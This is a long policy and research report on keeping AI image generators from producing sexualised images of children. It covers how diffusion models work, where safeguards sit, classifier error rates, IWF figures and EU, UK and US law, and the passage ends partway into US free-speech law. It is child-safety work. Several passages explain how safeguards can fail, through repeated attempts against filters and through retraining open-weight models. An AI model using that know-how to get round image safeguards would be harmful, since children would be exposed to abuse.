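# Preventing sexualised images of minors in AI image generators, and the effect of idealised images on adolescent body image

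## Key terms and how image generators work

AI image generators are programs that make a picture from a written description or alter a photograph according to written instructions. Using them takes no skill in drawing or photo editing, and the results can pass for photographs. They can harm young people in two ways. Someone can use a generator to make a sexualised image of a child, sometimes from an ordinary photograph of a real child. People can also use generators to very easily make more images of the slim, muscular and flawless bodies that adolescents already see in advertising and on social media, and that few people could have.

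These harms share a technology and not much else. A sexualised image of a real child wrongs the child in the picture, even if that child never sees it. With an idealised body the person at risk is the viewer, while the person shown may be an adult model who agreed to the shoot, or nobody at all. (Where a generator has invented the child, it is harder to say who the victim is. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) rejects the view that such material harms no one, and points among other things to its use in grooming and sexual extortion.)

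The law also treats the two kinds of image differently, so the remedies differ. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026), whereas a retouched swimwear advertisement is generally lawful. A company can try to block every sexualised image of a minor, and hotlines and police can pursue the ones that get through. Hardly anyone wants to delete every flattering picture of an adult, so the measures for idealised images are milder, such as labels, advertising rules and school lessons. Unlike the case against sexualised images of children, the case for these milder measures depends on evidence that the pictures affect the people who look at them.

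### What the terms cover

A child, or minor, is a person under 18, as Greijer and Doek (2025) recommend in *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, which they wrote for a working group that included UNICEF, Europol and INTERPOL. In law, a minor is someone below the age of majority, which a few countries set at an age other than 18, but this report uses the two words interchangeably. Many countries set the age of sexual consent between 14 and 16, but a sixteen-year-old who is over that age is still a child for the purposes of sexual exploitation.

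A sexualised image presents a person in a sexual way, however much skin is visible. A perfume advertisement in which two clothed adults embrace on a bed is sexualised but breaks no law, while the nudity in an anatomy textbook is not sexualised. Context can matter more than content. Greijer and Doek give the example of a family holiday snapshot of a small child in a bikini. A stranger who posts the unaltered picture to a forum for people with a sexual interest in children has put it to a sexual use. Greijer and Doek regard this as a serious violation of the child's privacy, whether or not the picture meets any legal test.

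"Sexualised" is therefore a broader term than "illegal", for images of children as well as adults. Most countries have no legal definition of "sexualised", according to Greijer and Doek, and in many of these countries some sexualised images of children fall outside the criminal law. A count of sexualised images therefore doesn't measure the number of crimes, though some of the images may well be criminal.

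Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the narrower category, covering images or video that the law treats as depicting the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. The exact legal definition varies by country. Many statutes still use the term "child pornography", which Greijer and Doek advise against because "pornography" suggests consenting adults and lawful entertainment.

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, whether or not a real child is recognisable in it. The category includes realistic imagery of fictional children, manipulated pictures of real children, and sexualised images involving identifiable children, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that take reports of such material.

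A nudification tool is software that alters a photograph of a clothed person to make the person appear undressed. Researchers sometimes use "nudification" more broadly. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), for example, applies "AI nudification" to any use of generative AI to make sexually explicit imagery of real people without their consent. If the person depicted is a child, the output can be CSAM.

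An idealised image is one that somebody has selected, edited or generated to match a narrow standard of attractiveness. Examples include a selfie chosen from forty attempts, a retouched magazine cover and an AI-generated picture of a fitness model who does not exist. An image of an adult can be both idealised and sexualised, as in much advertising.

### From caption to picture

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures, often billions of them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a common design. A text encoder turns words into numbers. An autoencoder compresses images and expands them again. A denoising network between the two is mainly responsible for connecting words to images.

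Suppose a training photograph is captioned "a yellow kite over a beach". During training, a program adds random noise to a compressed version of the picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing remains visible. The network then predicts the noise, using the caption as a clue, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many rounds on many pictures, the weights hold associations between words and appearances, such as what kites and beaches look like and how a small bright object sits against a sky.

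To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network uses the user's request (the "prompt") to predict which part of the picture is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. It repeats this step many times until the picture fits the prompt. Creţu and colleagues write this as *x = M(p, z)*, where *M* is the model, *p* the prompt, *z* the starting noise and *x* the resulting image. The same prompt gives a different picture when *z* changes, so one harmless result is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

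Models of this kind are called diffusion models. Other image generators are autoregressive, which means they build a picture in sequence, predicting each piece from the request and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, in contrast to its earlier DALL·E.

Editing adds a photograph to the input. The model works from the photograph and the instruction together, and tries to keep whatever the instruction leaves alone. If someone uploads a portrait of their grandmother and asks for the Eiffel Tower behind her, the face should still be hers. Providers compete on this: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) advertises more consistent edits, with more of the original detail retained when users change a setting or style. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for the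 next version, 2.6.)

Editing threatens real children more directly than generating images from text, because an edit starts with a particular person and preserves their likeness, while a model working from text alone will usually invent someone. Edits are also harder to check. A beach photograph is innocent, and a request to change someone's clothes often is too, but the combination may not be. OpenAI therefore analyses uploaded images and instructions both separately and together.

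### Why models can draw what they never saw

The standard example of an image generator's inventiveness is an avocado-shaped chair. A model trained on images of chairs and avocados can produce one even if its training data contains no avocado chairs. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) shows the same ability with animals in unnatural colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could generate lizards and goldfish in such colours, but it was less successful with pandas, tinting the lighting or background instead of the animal. The paper suggests this was probably because the model had not been trained on images of pandas in different colours.

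Outsiders can't be sure what data a commercial-scale model was trained on. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on simple drawings they had generated. Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 possible pairings. Models trained on only 11 of them still drew the unseen pairings with the right shape about 93% of the time and the right colour about 95% of the time. Both figures reached 100% once the training data included three quarters of the pairings.

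This ability has limits. When asked for a set number of a given shape, the models got the shape right only about one time in ten, mostly because the objects ran into each other. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels drew sizes outside that range correctly only about half the time. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far these results apply to natural images. Combining two familiar things seems much easier for these models than producing an unfamiliar one, and their failures seem too inconsistent for a developer to rely on.

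Creţu and colleagues point out that the United States definition of CSAM combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model can learn about children from family photographs and about sexual content from lawful pictures of adults, and may then be able to combine the two even if its training data contained no illegal images. Deleting CSAM from the data is still necessary, because models reproduce what they learn from and the material is itself a record of abuse. But deletion does not remove the risk, and a developer who relies on filtering the training data for protection also has to remove at least one of the two lawful kinds of image.

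Both choices have drawbacks. Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children, because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and so hard to filter, but a model trained without images of children is also worse at drawing playgrounds. Child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children only from datasets that include adult sexual content. Early results on whether filters can find all the images of children are not encouraging.

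### Who controls the safeguards

A closed model is one that users can reach only through its provider's service. The weights stay on the provider's computers, which process every request, so the provider can refuse a request, inspect the result, keep records, suspend a customer and quickly tighten the rules.

An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. Good reasons to publish these files include research, cost and privacy. After release, however, the developer can't see users' requests or the resulting images, and can't recall the copies. Whoever runs the model decides which checks to use. The developer's influence lies mostly in decisions made before release, above all the choice of training data. After release, the websites that host models for download have more influence. Thorn (2026), an American non-profit that builds child-safety technology, makes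 a similar distinction in its advice to companies. It recommends that cloud services monitor requests and uploads and scan outputs. Its separate list for open-source models starts with hosting.

Creţu and colleagues set different standards for protecting closed and open-weight models. A closed model is well defended if misusing it would take an impractically large number of attempts. The standard is higher for an open-weight model because a misuser can retrain it. Undoing its protection should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

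A safeguard can act at six points. The list below draws on the headings NIST, the United States standards agency, used for the subject in 2024, and on the layers in OpenAI's system card.

- Training data: the developer removes chosen kinds of image before the model learns from them (training-data filtering).
- The request: a program reads the user's words and refuses before any picture exists.
- The uploaded photo: the service checks what the user wants to edit, alone and together with the instruction.
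- The finished image: a last check before the user sees anything.
- The account: the provider looks for patterns over time, suspends repeat offenders and reports suspected crimes.
- Distribution: social networks, app stores and model hosts remove images or tools. Hidden watermarks and origin data in the file can help them recognise a generated picture.

A closed provider can work at the first five of these and assist with the sixth. The account level deserves more attention than it tends to get because users can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If a filter stops 99 requests in 100, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through is about 63%. Besides lowering *r* with better filters, a provider can lower *n* by limiting repeated attempts.

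### Fingerprints, classifiers and their errors

Most of the automatic checks at these points use one of two techniques. The first, hash matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. The service doing the comparison needs only the list, not the illegal images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, recommends "perceptual" hashes, which still match after someone resizes or compresses a picture. A newly generated picture is not on any list, however. Hotlines and clearing houses add AI-generated files only after someone has found and confirmed them, so hash matching works better against the recirculation of known images than against the creation of new ones.

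For new material, a service needs a classifier, a program that assigns an image or text to a category, such as "contains a child". Classifiers miss some of the items they are meant to find and flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of the items sought that the classifier finds, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Suppose a developer runs a "contains a child" classifier over 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a child. It flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900, a false positive rate of 2%. Of the 288 flagged pictures, 90 show a child, so its precision is 31%. Now suppose only 10 of the 10,000 pictures show a child. With the same recall and false positive rate, the classifier flags 9 of them and about 200 others. Its precision falls to about 4% because pictures of children are rarer in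 this set.

Whether a miss or a false alarm matters more depends on how the classifier is used. When it filters training data, a miss leaves an image of a child in the data, while a false alarm removes one picture out of billions. When it checks a user's account, a false alarm can lead to an accusation against an innocent parent, which is one reason OpenAI advises human review of the most serious flags.

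Until recently, outsiders could rarely see these numbers. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified CSAM. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier with a model card, a document that explains how the developer built and tested a system. The card covers the classifier's performance across demographic groups and how to interpret its precision. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed this as the information a platform needs to use such a tool well. A platform would still have to measure precision on its own traffic, because the same classifier will have lower precision on a service where the material is rare than on one where it is common.

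## Harm to children and the case for prohibition

Nobody knows how common AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is. The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that takes reports of CSAM and searches for it online. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

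AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF finds. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF reports 4,586 AI-generated images for 2025, about 1% of all the images its staff judged criminal. The share is higher for video, where about 5% of the 63,682 criminal files in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* were AI-generated.

The rate of growth depends on what is counted. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), but one report can lead to a single picture or to a page with thousands. The combined number of images and videos rose by 14% to 8,029 in 2025, which implies about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Videos rose more than 260-fold from a very low base. Still images seem to have fallen by about a third, if the IWF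 counted both years in the same way.

That fall didn't last. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex, compared with 97% in 2025.

The two totals for 2025, 4,586 and 4,512, differ by 74 images, and the reason isn't clear. The larger total includes 180 "grids" (single files that combine several pictures), for which the IWF records severity but not age or sex. Excluding them gives 4,406, so grids alone don't explain the gap. The 81 non-photographic AI images, such as cartoons, don't explain it either, because the IWF counts them separately. The IWF's video total also changed slightly, from 3,440 in *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026), published in January, to 3,443 in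 March. Perhaps staff revise the totals as they recheck files. The discrepancy matters little here because the 2026 half-year figure is 40% above the smaller total and 38% above the larger.

### Why a hotline's count is not a measure of prevalence

The IWF counts the material its staff found and assessed, so its totals do not measure prevalence, which is the proportion of some population, such as all children or all images online, that is affected. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a team of 17 analysts who search for material and respond to public reports, so the totals depend partly on where they look and how much time they have.

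The IWF also counts files rather than children. If someone changes one pixel of an image, the IWF's system treats the result as a new image with its own hash. One child may appear in hundreds of files, and one person who makes many images could shift the yearly total or the share in Category A.

Other features of the count lower it. Desmarais reports in *‘Infinite violations’* that the IWF's analysts can't go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces, and that the charity calls its data "a partial view". Analysts label an item as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is fake, or if its maker left information about how AI was used. Better generators make fewer such mistakes, so analysts are probably counting some AI-generated files as ordinary photographs, and the number of these files may be growing.

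The 8,029 files are best treated as a minimum count. They show that thousands of realistic AI-generated CSAM files exist and that video became practical to make during 2025, but they can't show how many children this material affects.

### What young people report

Some children contact the IWF themselves. Report Remove, which the charity runs with the counselling service Childline, lets under-18s in the UK ask for help removing or blocking sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they believe an image is fake. The service received 397 reports with at least one suspected fake in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

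"Faked" here means that the child believes the image was digitally edited in some way, so not all of these cases involve generative AI. The child is in a good position to know that the scene shown never happened, though, probably better than an analyst. Publicity can also increase reports. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* records 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, a 66% increase, and attributes part of the increase to work with police and schools to publicise the service.

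Surveys can reach children who never contact a hotline. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), published in PLOS One, reports a survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. In January 2025, 55.3% said they had made at least one image with a nudification tool, 54.4% said they had received one, and 36.3% said someone had made an image of them without their consent.

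Steel ties the first figure to pictures that American teenagers made of themselves, so it doesn't show that most of them have nudified a classmate. Even on Steel's reading, there are good reasons to doubt the figure.

Steel describes the survey as "nationally representative" in the abstract, but Qualtrics, a survey company, drew the participants from a commercial panel by demographic quota, not random sampling. Qualtrics showed 9,098 parents a consent form with the full list of questions, and 967 agreed. Parents who will let a child answer questions about naked AI images may differ from those who won't. They might be unusually relaxed about the subject, or they might already have had trouble of this kind at home. Steel acknowledges this possible bias. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the range and had to be excluded, so the panel had apparently misclassified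 more than a quarter of them.

The wording is also loose. Steel defined nudification tools as apps, websites or other software "that shows what individuals might look like without clothing", and asked about "naked" images, which need not be sexual. Participants chose among five answers, from never to regularly, and everything except "never" counted as use. Someone who tried a tool once therefore counted the same as a regular user, and Steel thinks most of the use was exploratory. Someone who answered at random would also have had an 80% chance of counting as a user. But careless answers can't fully explain the result. To raise a true rate of 10% to 55%, about two thirds of the sample would have had to answer at random, despite several checks for random answers.

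Other surveys give much lower numbers. Thorn questioned 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 between 7 September and 7 October, a few months before Steel (Education Week, 2025). In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes and 10% said they personally knew a victim. Common Sense Media (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of someone connected with their school. If more than a third of teenagers were victims, far more than 12% should have heard of a case. Steel cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 14.8% of young people had sent a sexual image of any kind, which makes 55% for one new type of image hard to believe.

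Steel's survey is reasonable evidence that some teenagers use these tools on themselves and each other, and that boys are more likely than girls to do so regularly, but it does not reliably show how many teenagers use them this way. Thorn's figure of 6% fits the other evidence better, and would still mean nearly two pupils in a class of thirty.

### The reasons for prohibition

The most direct reason for prohibition is harm to the child in the picture. Steel summarises earlier research in which victims of sexual deepfakes described worrying, when out in public, about who had seen the images, avoiding social media and feeling powerless to stop what was happening. People whose real images have circulated react similarly. A viewer may not know that an image is fake, and a classmate who does know can still use it to humiliate someone.

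The way adults respond can also cause harm. Common Sense Media reports that a Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making nude images of her and her friends.

Research on victims is recent, and Steel calls for studies that follow people over time. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that 84% of teenagers called such images harmful, most often because of emotional distress or damage to reputation. This figure measures the opinions of teenagers, few of whom had been victims, so it can't show how severe the harm is or how long it lasts. But the case for prohibition doesn't need a precise estimate of distress, because making a sexual image of a real child wrongs that child regardless.

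A second group of victims is people whose abuse was photographed or filmed in the past. The IWF's analysts report seeing known victims in newly generated scenes, often showing worse abuse than the original material. The number of abuse images depicting these survivors therefore keeps growing. The new images also weaken the protection that hash matching gives survivors, because the files aren't on any hash list.

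The IWF publishes no count of how many survivors this affects. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) notes that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim. Known victims may therefore be over-represented in the images analysts label as AI. That affects estimates of scale, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the practice exists, because recognising these children is part of the analysts' work.

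Extortion is a third reason. Of the 1,175 Report Remove reports in which the IWF confirmed illegal imagery in 2025, 394 contained signs that someone was threatening to spread the images, usually for money. Boys made 98% of these 394 reports. By October 2026, the year's extortion reports had passed the 2025 total, and boys were involved in 95% of them, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026).

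Most of this extortion probably still relies on real images. In the typical case the IWF describes, a boy believes he is exchanging pictures with someone his own age, while the children in the AI-generated images its analysts find elsewhere are almost all girls. This suggests that the two problems only partly overlap, though the IWF doesn't say how many of the 394 reports involved fakes. Extortionists used to need something the child had shared or a secret recording of the child. With AI, an ordinary photograph may be enough, so telling children never to send nude pictures no longer fully protects them.

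The fourth reason is that realistic fakes can mislead investigators. Police who find an image of abuse need to know whether there is a child to rescue. If fakes are common, they may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist or, much worse, dismiss an image of a real child as synthetic. The IWF also describes a "deepfake defence", in which a defendant claims that genuine evidence of abuse was AI-generated.

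This kind of uncertainty already hinders the assessment of suspected abuse images. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 files from the UK police database of such images. It judged a significant proportion non-criminal, in many cases because the image fell below the legal threshold or because staff couldn't be sure that it showed a child. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours of work AI-generated images add or how many prosecutions they have spoiled. They make up about 1% of the images the IWF identifies as criminal, so the extra volume is modest so far. The greater harm is likely to be doubt about whether the other 99% are real.

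The last reason is normalisation, the idea that seeing abuse makes viewers more likely to accept it or commit it. The IWF states that AI-generated CSAM strengthens viewers' sexual interest in children, makes extreme violence seem ordinary and makes viewers more likely to go on to physically abuse a child. It cites no study to support these claims in its summary of the evidence. The high share of AI videos in Category A does not measure their effect on viewers, though it is sometimes taken as support for these claims.

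The claim that these images normalise abuse would be difficult to test well. Researchers could not ethically show such material to randomly chosen people and track who offends. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not show whether the images lead to abuse, because people already inclined to abuse children are more likely to seek them out. Studies of convicted offenders leave out those who were never caught. The claim may be true, but the other four reasons for prohibition have better support and are enough to justify it.

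### Images of children who do not exist

All of these reasons are easiest to apply when the picture shows a real child. Suppose instead that a generator invents the child, that its developer trained it only on lawful pictures, and that the person who made the image never shows it to anyone. No child was abused to make it and no child's likeness appears in it. Criminal law usually punishes people for harming others or putting them at risk, so the objection runs, and here it would punish someone for a private fantasy, however repellent. (American courts have taken this objection seriously, as the next section explains.)

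The first premise is often false. The IWF reports that people often train models on images of real victims, and a picture from such a model depends on real abuse even if the face in it is new. But Creţu and colleagues' account of combined concepts implies that a model may be able to produce illegal images after learning only from lawful ones, so this reply doesn't cover every case.

A better reply is that investigators can't tell a realistic picture of an invented child from a picture of a real one, and the maker's word is poor evidence. If fictional images were lawful, anyone found with real abuse material could claim that a computer had produced it, and prosecutors would have to disprove the claim for each file. This argument doesn't depend on how the images affect viewers, but it applies only to realistic images and gives little reason to ban a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph.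 UK law also prohibits some non-photographic images, and defending that rule requires other grounds, such as the use of images in grooming or the disputed claim about normalisation.

The IWF's count of 8,029 files doesn't separate images of wholly invented children from images of real ones. The objection doesn't apply to nudified photographs, which start from a real person.

### Could AI images replace real abuse material?

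Some people go further and argue that fictional images might protect children. If people who now seek recordings of real abuse accepted synthetic images instead, demand for those recordings would fall, and perhaps fewer people would abuse children to produce them. That would be an important benefit, so the claim deserves a proper answer.

The IWF's figures show no sign that AI-generated images are replacing real ones, but they can't rule it out. The charity described 2025, the year AI video spread, as the worst on record for the abuse material its analysts found. However, the totals rise when analysts search more. AI-generated images were also such a small share that even if every one had replaced a real image, the number of real images would have fallen by only about 1%, too small a drop to detect in data of this kind.

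A convincing study would need to show that people with access to synthetic images then viewed less real material, or that fewer children were abused where synthetic images were easier to obtain. Either result would be hard to establish, because viewers have strong reasons to hide what they do and many cases of child abuse are never discovered. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the images from the effects of changes in policing and reporting over the same period.

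A fall in demand also might not prevent much abuse, because not everyone who abuses children and records it is responding to demand from strangers. The IWF's observations of known victims in new scenes suggest that some users want AI imagery of particular real children, and such imagery is not a harmless substitute.

Replacement and normalisation are both unproven and support opposite policies, but the risks of acting on them are unequal. If a government legalised realistic synthetic images and the replacement theory turned out to be wrong, children would be harmed, and the images would be very hard to withdraw from circulation. If the theory is right, keeping the ban would also leave children exposed to abuse that synthetic images might have prevented. But the known harms to investigations and to past victims weigh against legalising the images.

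### When the maker is a child

A prohibition aimed at adult offenders also covers teenagers. Steel notes that most of the activities in the survey break United States federal law, including those that everyone involved agreed to. American law has no exemption for sexual images that adolescents make consensually, though prosecutors often choose to leave such cases to education or school discipline. Steel suggests that lawmakers consider specific exceptions for images that teenagers in the same age group consensually make and send each other.

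The case for such an exception is strongest for a seventeen-year-old who alters a picture of herself. None of the reasons for prohibition seems to justify giving her a criminal record, although the image could still leak and add to the material that investigators have to sort. But a boy who nudifies a classmate's picture without her agreement harms her whatever his age. His age is a reason for a milder penalty, but she still needs the image removed.

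## What the law prohibits in the EU, the UK and the United States

A law against AI-generated CSAM can target four things: making or sharing an image, possessing one, supplying a tool that makes such images, and a company's failure to prevent people from misusing a lawful service. A legal system that covers only one of these leaves gaps, because a person can sell a nudification tool without ever making an illegal image, or possess an illegal image without having helped to make it.

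| Target | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing an image | National criminal laws based on Directive 2011/93/EU | Protection of Children Act 1978 | Federal child pornography and obscenity statutes; Take It Down Act (sharing only) |
| Possessing an image | National criminal laws based on the same directive | Criminal Justice Act 1988; Coroners and Justice Act 2009 | The same federal statutes, with a constitutional limit for some fictional images kept at home |
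| Supplying a tool | AI Act | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | No specific ban in these statutes |
| Failing to prevent misuse | AI Act; Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act 2023 | Take It Down Act (removal on request) |

### The EU's ban on AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works much like a product-safety law, placing duties on companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to that article. Article 5(1)(bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Article 5(1)(ba) covers those that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

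The CSAM ban takes its definition from Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's main criminal legislation on child sexual abuse. That definition includes realistic images of a child, so the ban applies even if a system generates only images of children who don't exist.

Almost any capable image generator could in principle produce illegal images, and lawmakers didn't want to ban them all. The ban on supplying a system therefore applies only if the system meets one of two tests.

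One test is whether the system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate CSAM. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The test covers a provider who openly markets a system for this purpose, but another provider could describe the same software as a general photo editor.

The other test covers that supplier, as well as companies that never wanted their product to make CSAM. Under this test, the ban applies only if a system meets two conditions. The first is that its design, training or features make CSAM "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The second is that it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

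"Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again, but the regulation sets no failure rate. If a service produces a prohibited image in one of every 200 attempts to misuse it, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator could reasonably call such a failure reproducible, though the provider might call it a rare error.

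The standard for safeguards is also open to argument. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the outcome, but the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose and help courts interpret it, allow measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood if they match the state of the art. The European Union gives examples such as cleaning training data, teaching models to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse, but it doesn't require any particular combination. A provider can't rely indefinitely on a filter that was good at launch, because the state of the art will improve.

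Open-weight models are the hardest case. If someone retrains a downloaded model to make CSAM, its original developer can argue that this was a "significant technical modification" and that the ban doesn't apply to the original. The person who retrains the model and then offers it to others could also be a provider. This is a much lower bar than the train-from-scratch standard that Creţu and colleagues proposed. Under the recitals, what corrections are reasonable also depends on a model's release strategy, and a developer can do little about copies that others already hold. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls on regulators to apply the nudification ban to the misuse of open-weight models too.

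The ban on use covers only those who deploy a system in order to generate CSAM, including by getting around the safeguards of a lawful one. It doesn't cover accidental results, or the lawful use of a system whose provider should have protected it better. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" leaves out people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so it is doubtful whether the ban reaches a person acting alone at home. National criminal law would still apply to that person. The Commission may clarify such points in guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

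### Nudification, speech and enforcement

The nudification ban uses the same two tests for providers, but it protects adults as well as children and depends on whether the person depicted consented. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoonish pictures, partial nudity that leaves intimate parts covered, and edits that don't make an existing picture more explicit, such as a new background.

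The two bans overlap for images of children. The CSAM ban has no exception for consent, so a provider can't defend a system by arguing that a fifteen-year-old agreed. The nudification ban may cover an altered photograph that falls outside the directive's definition of CSAM, which requires a primarily sexual purpose for some images.

According to the recitals, both bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but the interference is proportionate, partly because providers of general systems need only take reasonable measures. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the planned ban on sexualised deepfakes but warned lawmakers not to prohibit legitimate uses. The final text partly addresses this concern by allowing medical images and clothing try-on software.

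Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products. The European Commission's AI Office will handle some of the largest cases, because the regulation gives it sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those embedded in very large platforms.

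Removing images that are already online is mainly a matter for the Digital Services Act (DSA), not the AI Act. The DSA governs online platforms and search engines, and the Commission is investigating X under it. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA may not cover a nudification app at all. The Commission can still press the services through which people find these apps. Techkoll reports that the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they have done to stop the apps spreading.

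Shultz and colleagues add that the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm they found was on small sites, often outside the EU. They studied images of women in the European Parliament, so the pattern for images of children could differ.

### The unfinished EU criminal law

Directive 2011/93/EU requires each member state to pass its own law making specified acts criminal. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on a revised version. It would create offences involving new technology and give prosecutors more time to bring charges, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). INHOPE adds that the revision covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), deepfakes, and AI systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM.

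On 2 December 2026 the agreement still awaited formal adoption, after which member states will need time to write it into national law. Until they do, the EU has a directly applicable ban on supplying these systems but no common criminal offence of building one.

Negotiations also continue on a separate regulation that would require online services to assess risks and to detect, report and remove CSAM. Temporary rules allow companies to search for CSAM voluntarily until 3 April 2028.

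### The UK: images, models and services

The UK's main law on these images, the Protection of Children Act 1978, makes it a crime in England and Wales to take, make or share an indecent photograph of a child. Parliament extended it in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", meaning computer-made images that appear to be photographs. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the overall impression it gives, even if no real child exists. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession an offence. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar laws.

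The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, which covers images that nobody would mistake for a photograph, such as drawings and cartoons. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and must have certain sexual content. This threshold is higher than the one for photographs, which is fitting because the case for banning such images is weaker.

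The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers software and electronic files made or adapted to create CSAM, so it can include a modified open-weight model. Police who find such a model on a suspect's computer don't need to prove that the suspect has used it.

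This offence resembles the EU's intended-purpose test, but it applies to private individuals and carries a prison sentence. It doesn't obviously cover a general image generator with poor safeguards, or a nudification tool whose maker intended it for pictures of adults. (In December 2025 the government announced that it would ban nudification tools separately.)

Services with weak safeguards come under the Online Safety Act 2023 instead. The Act requires social networks, search engines and other services that carry users' content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

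Parliament designed those duties for content shared between users. In early 2026, Ofcom explained that the Act might not cover a chatbot if users interacted only with the chatbot itself and it did not search the web or produce pornography. Ministers promised the following month to close this gap. UK rules now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues note, whereas the EU sets no fixed deadline.

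### American free-speech law before AI

The United States has the most complicated rules, because the First Amendment to its Constitution stops the government from banning most speech, including most pictures. Two exceptions are relevant to sexualised images of minors, and courts justify them differently.

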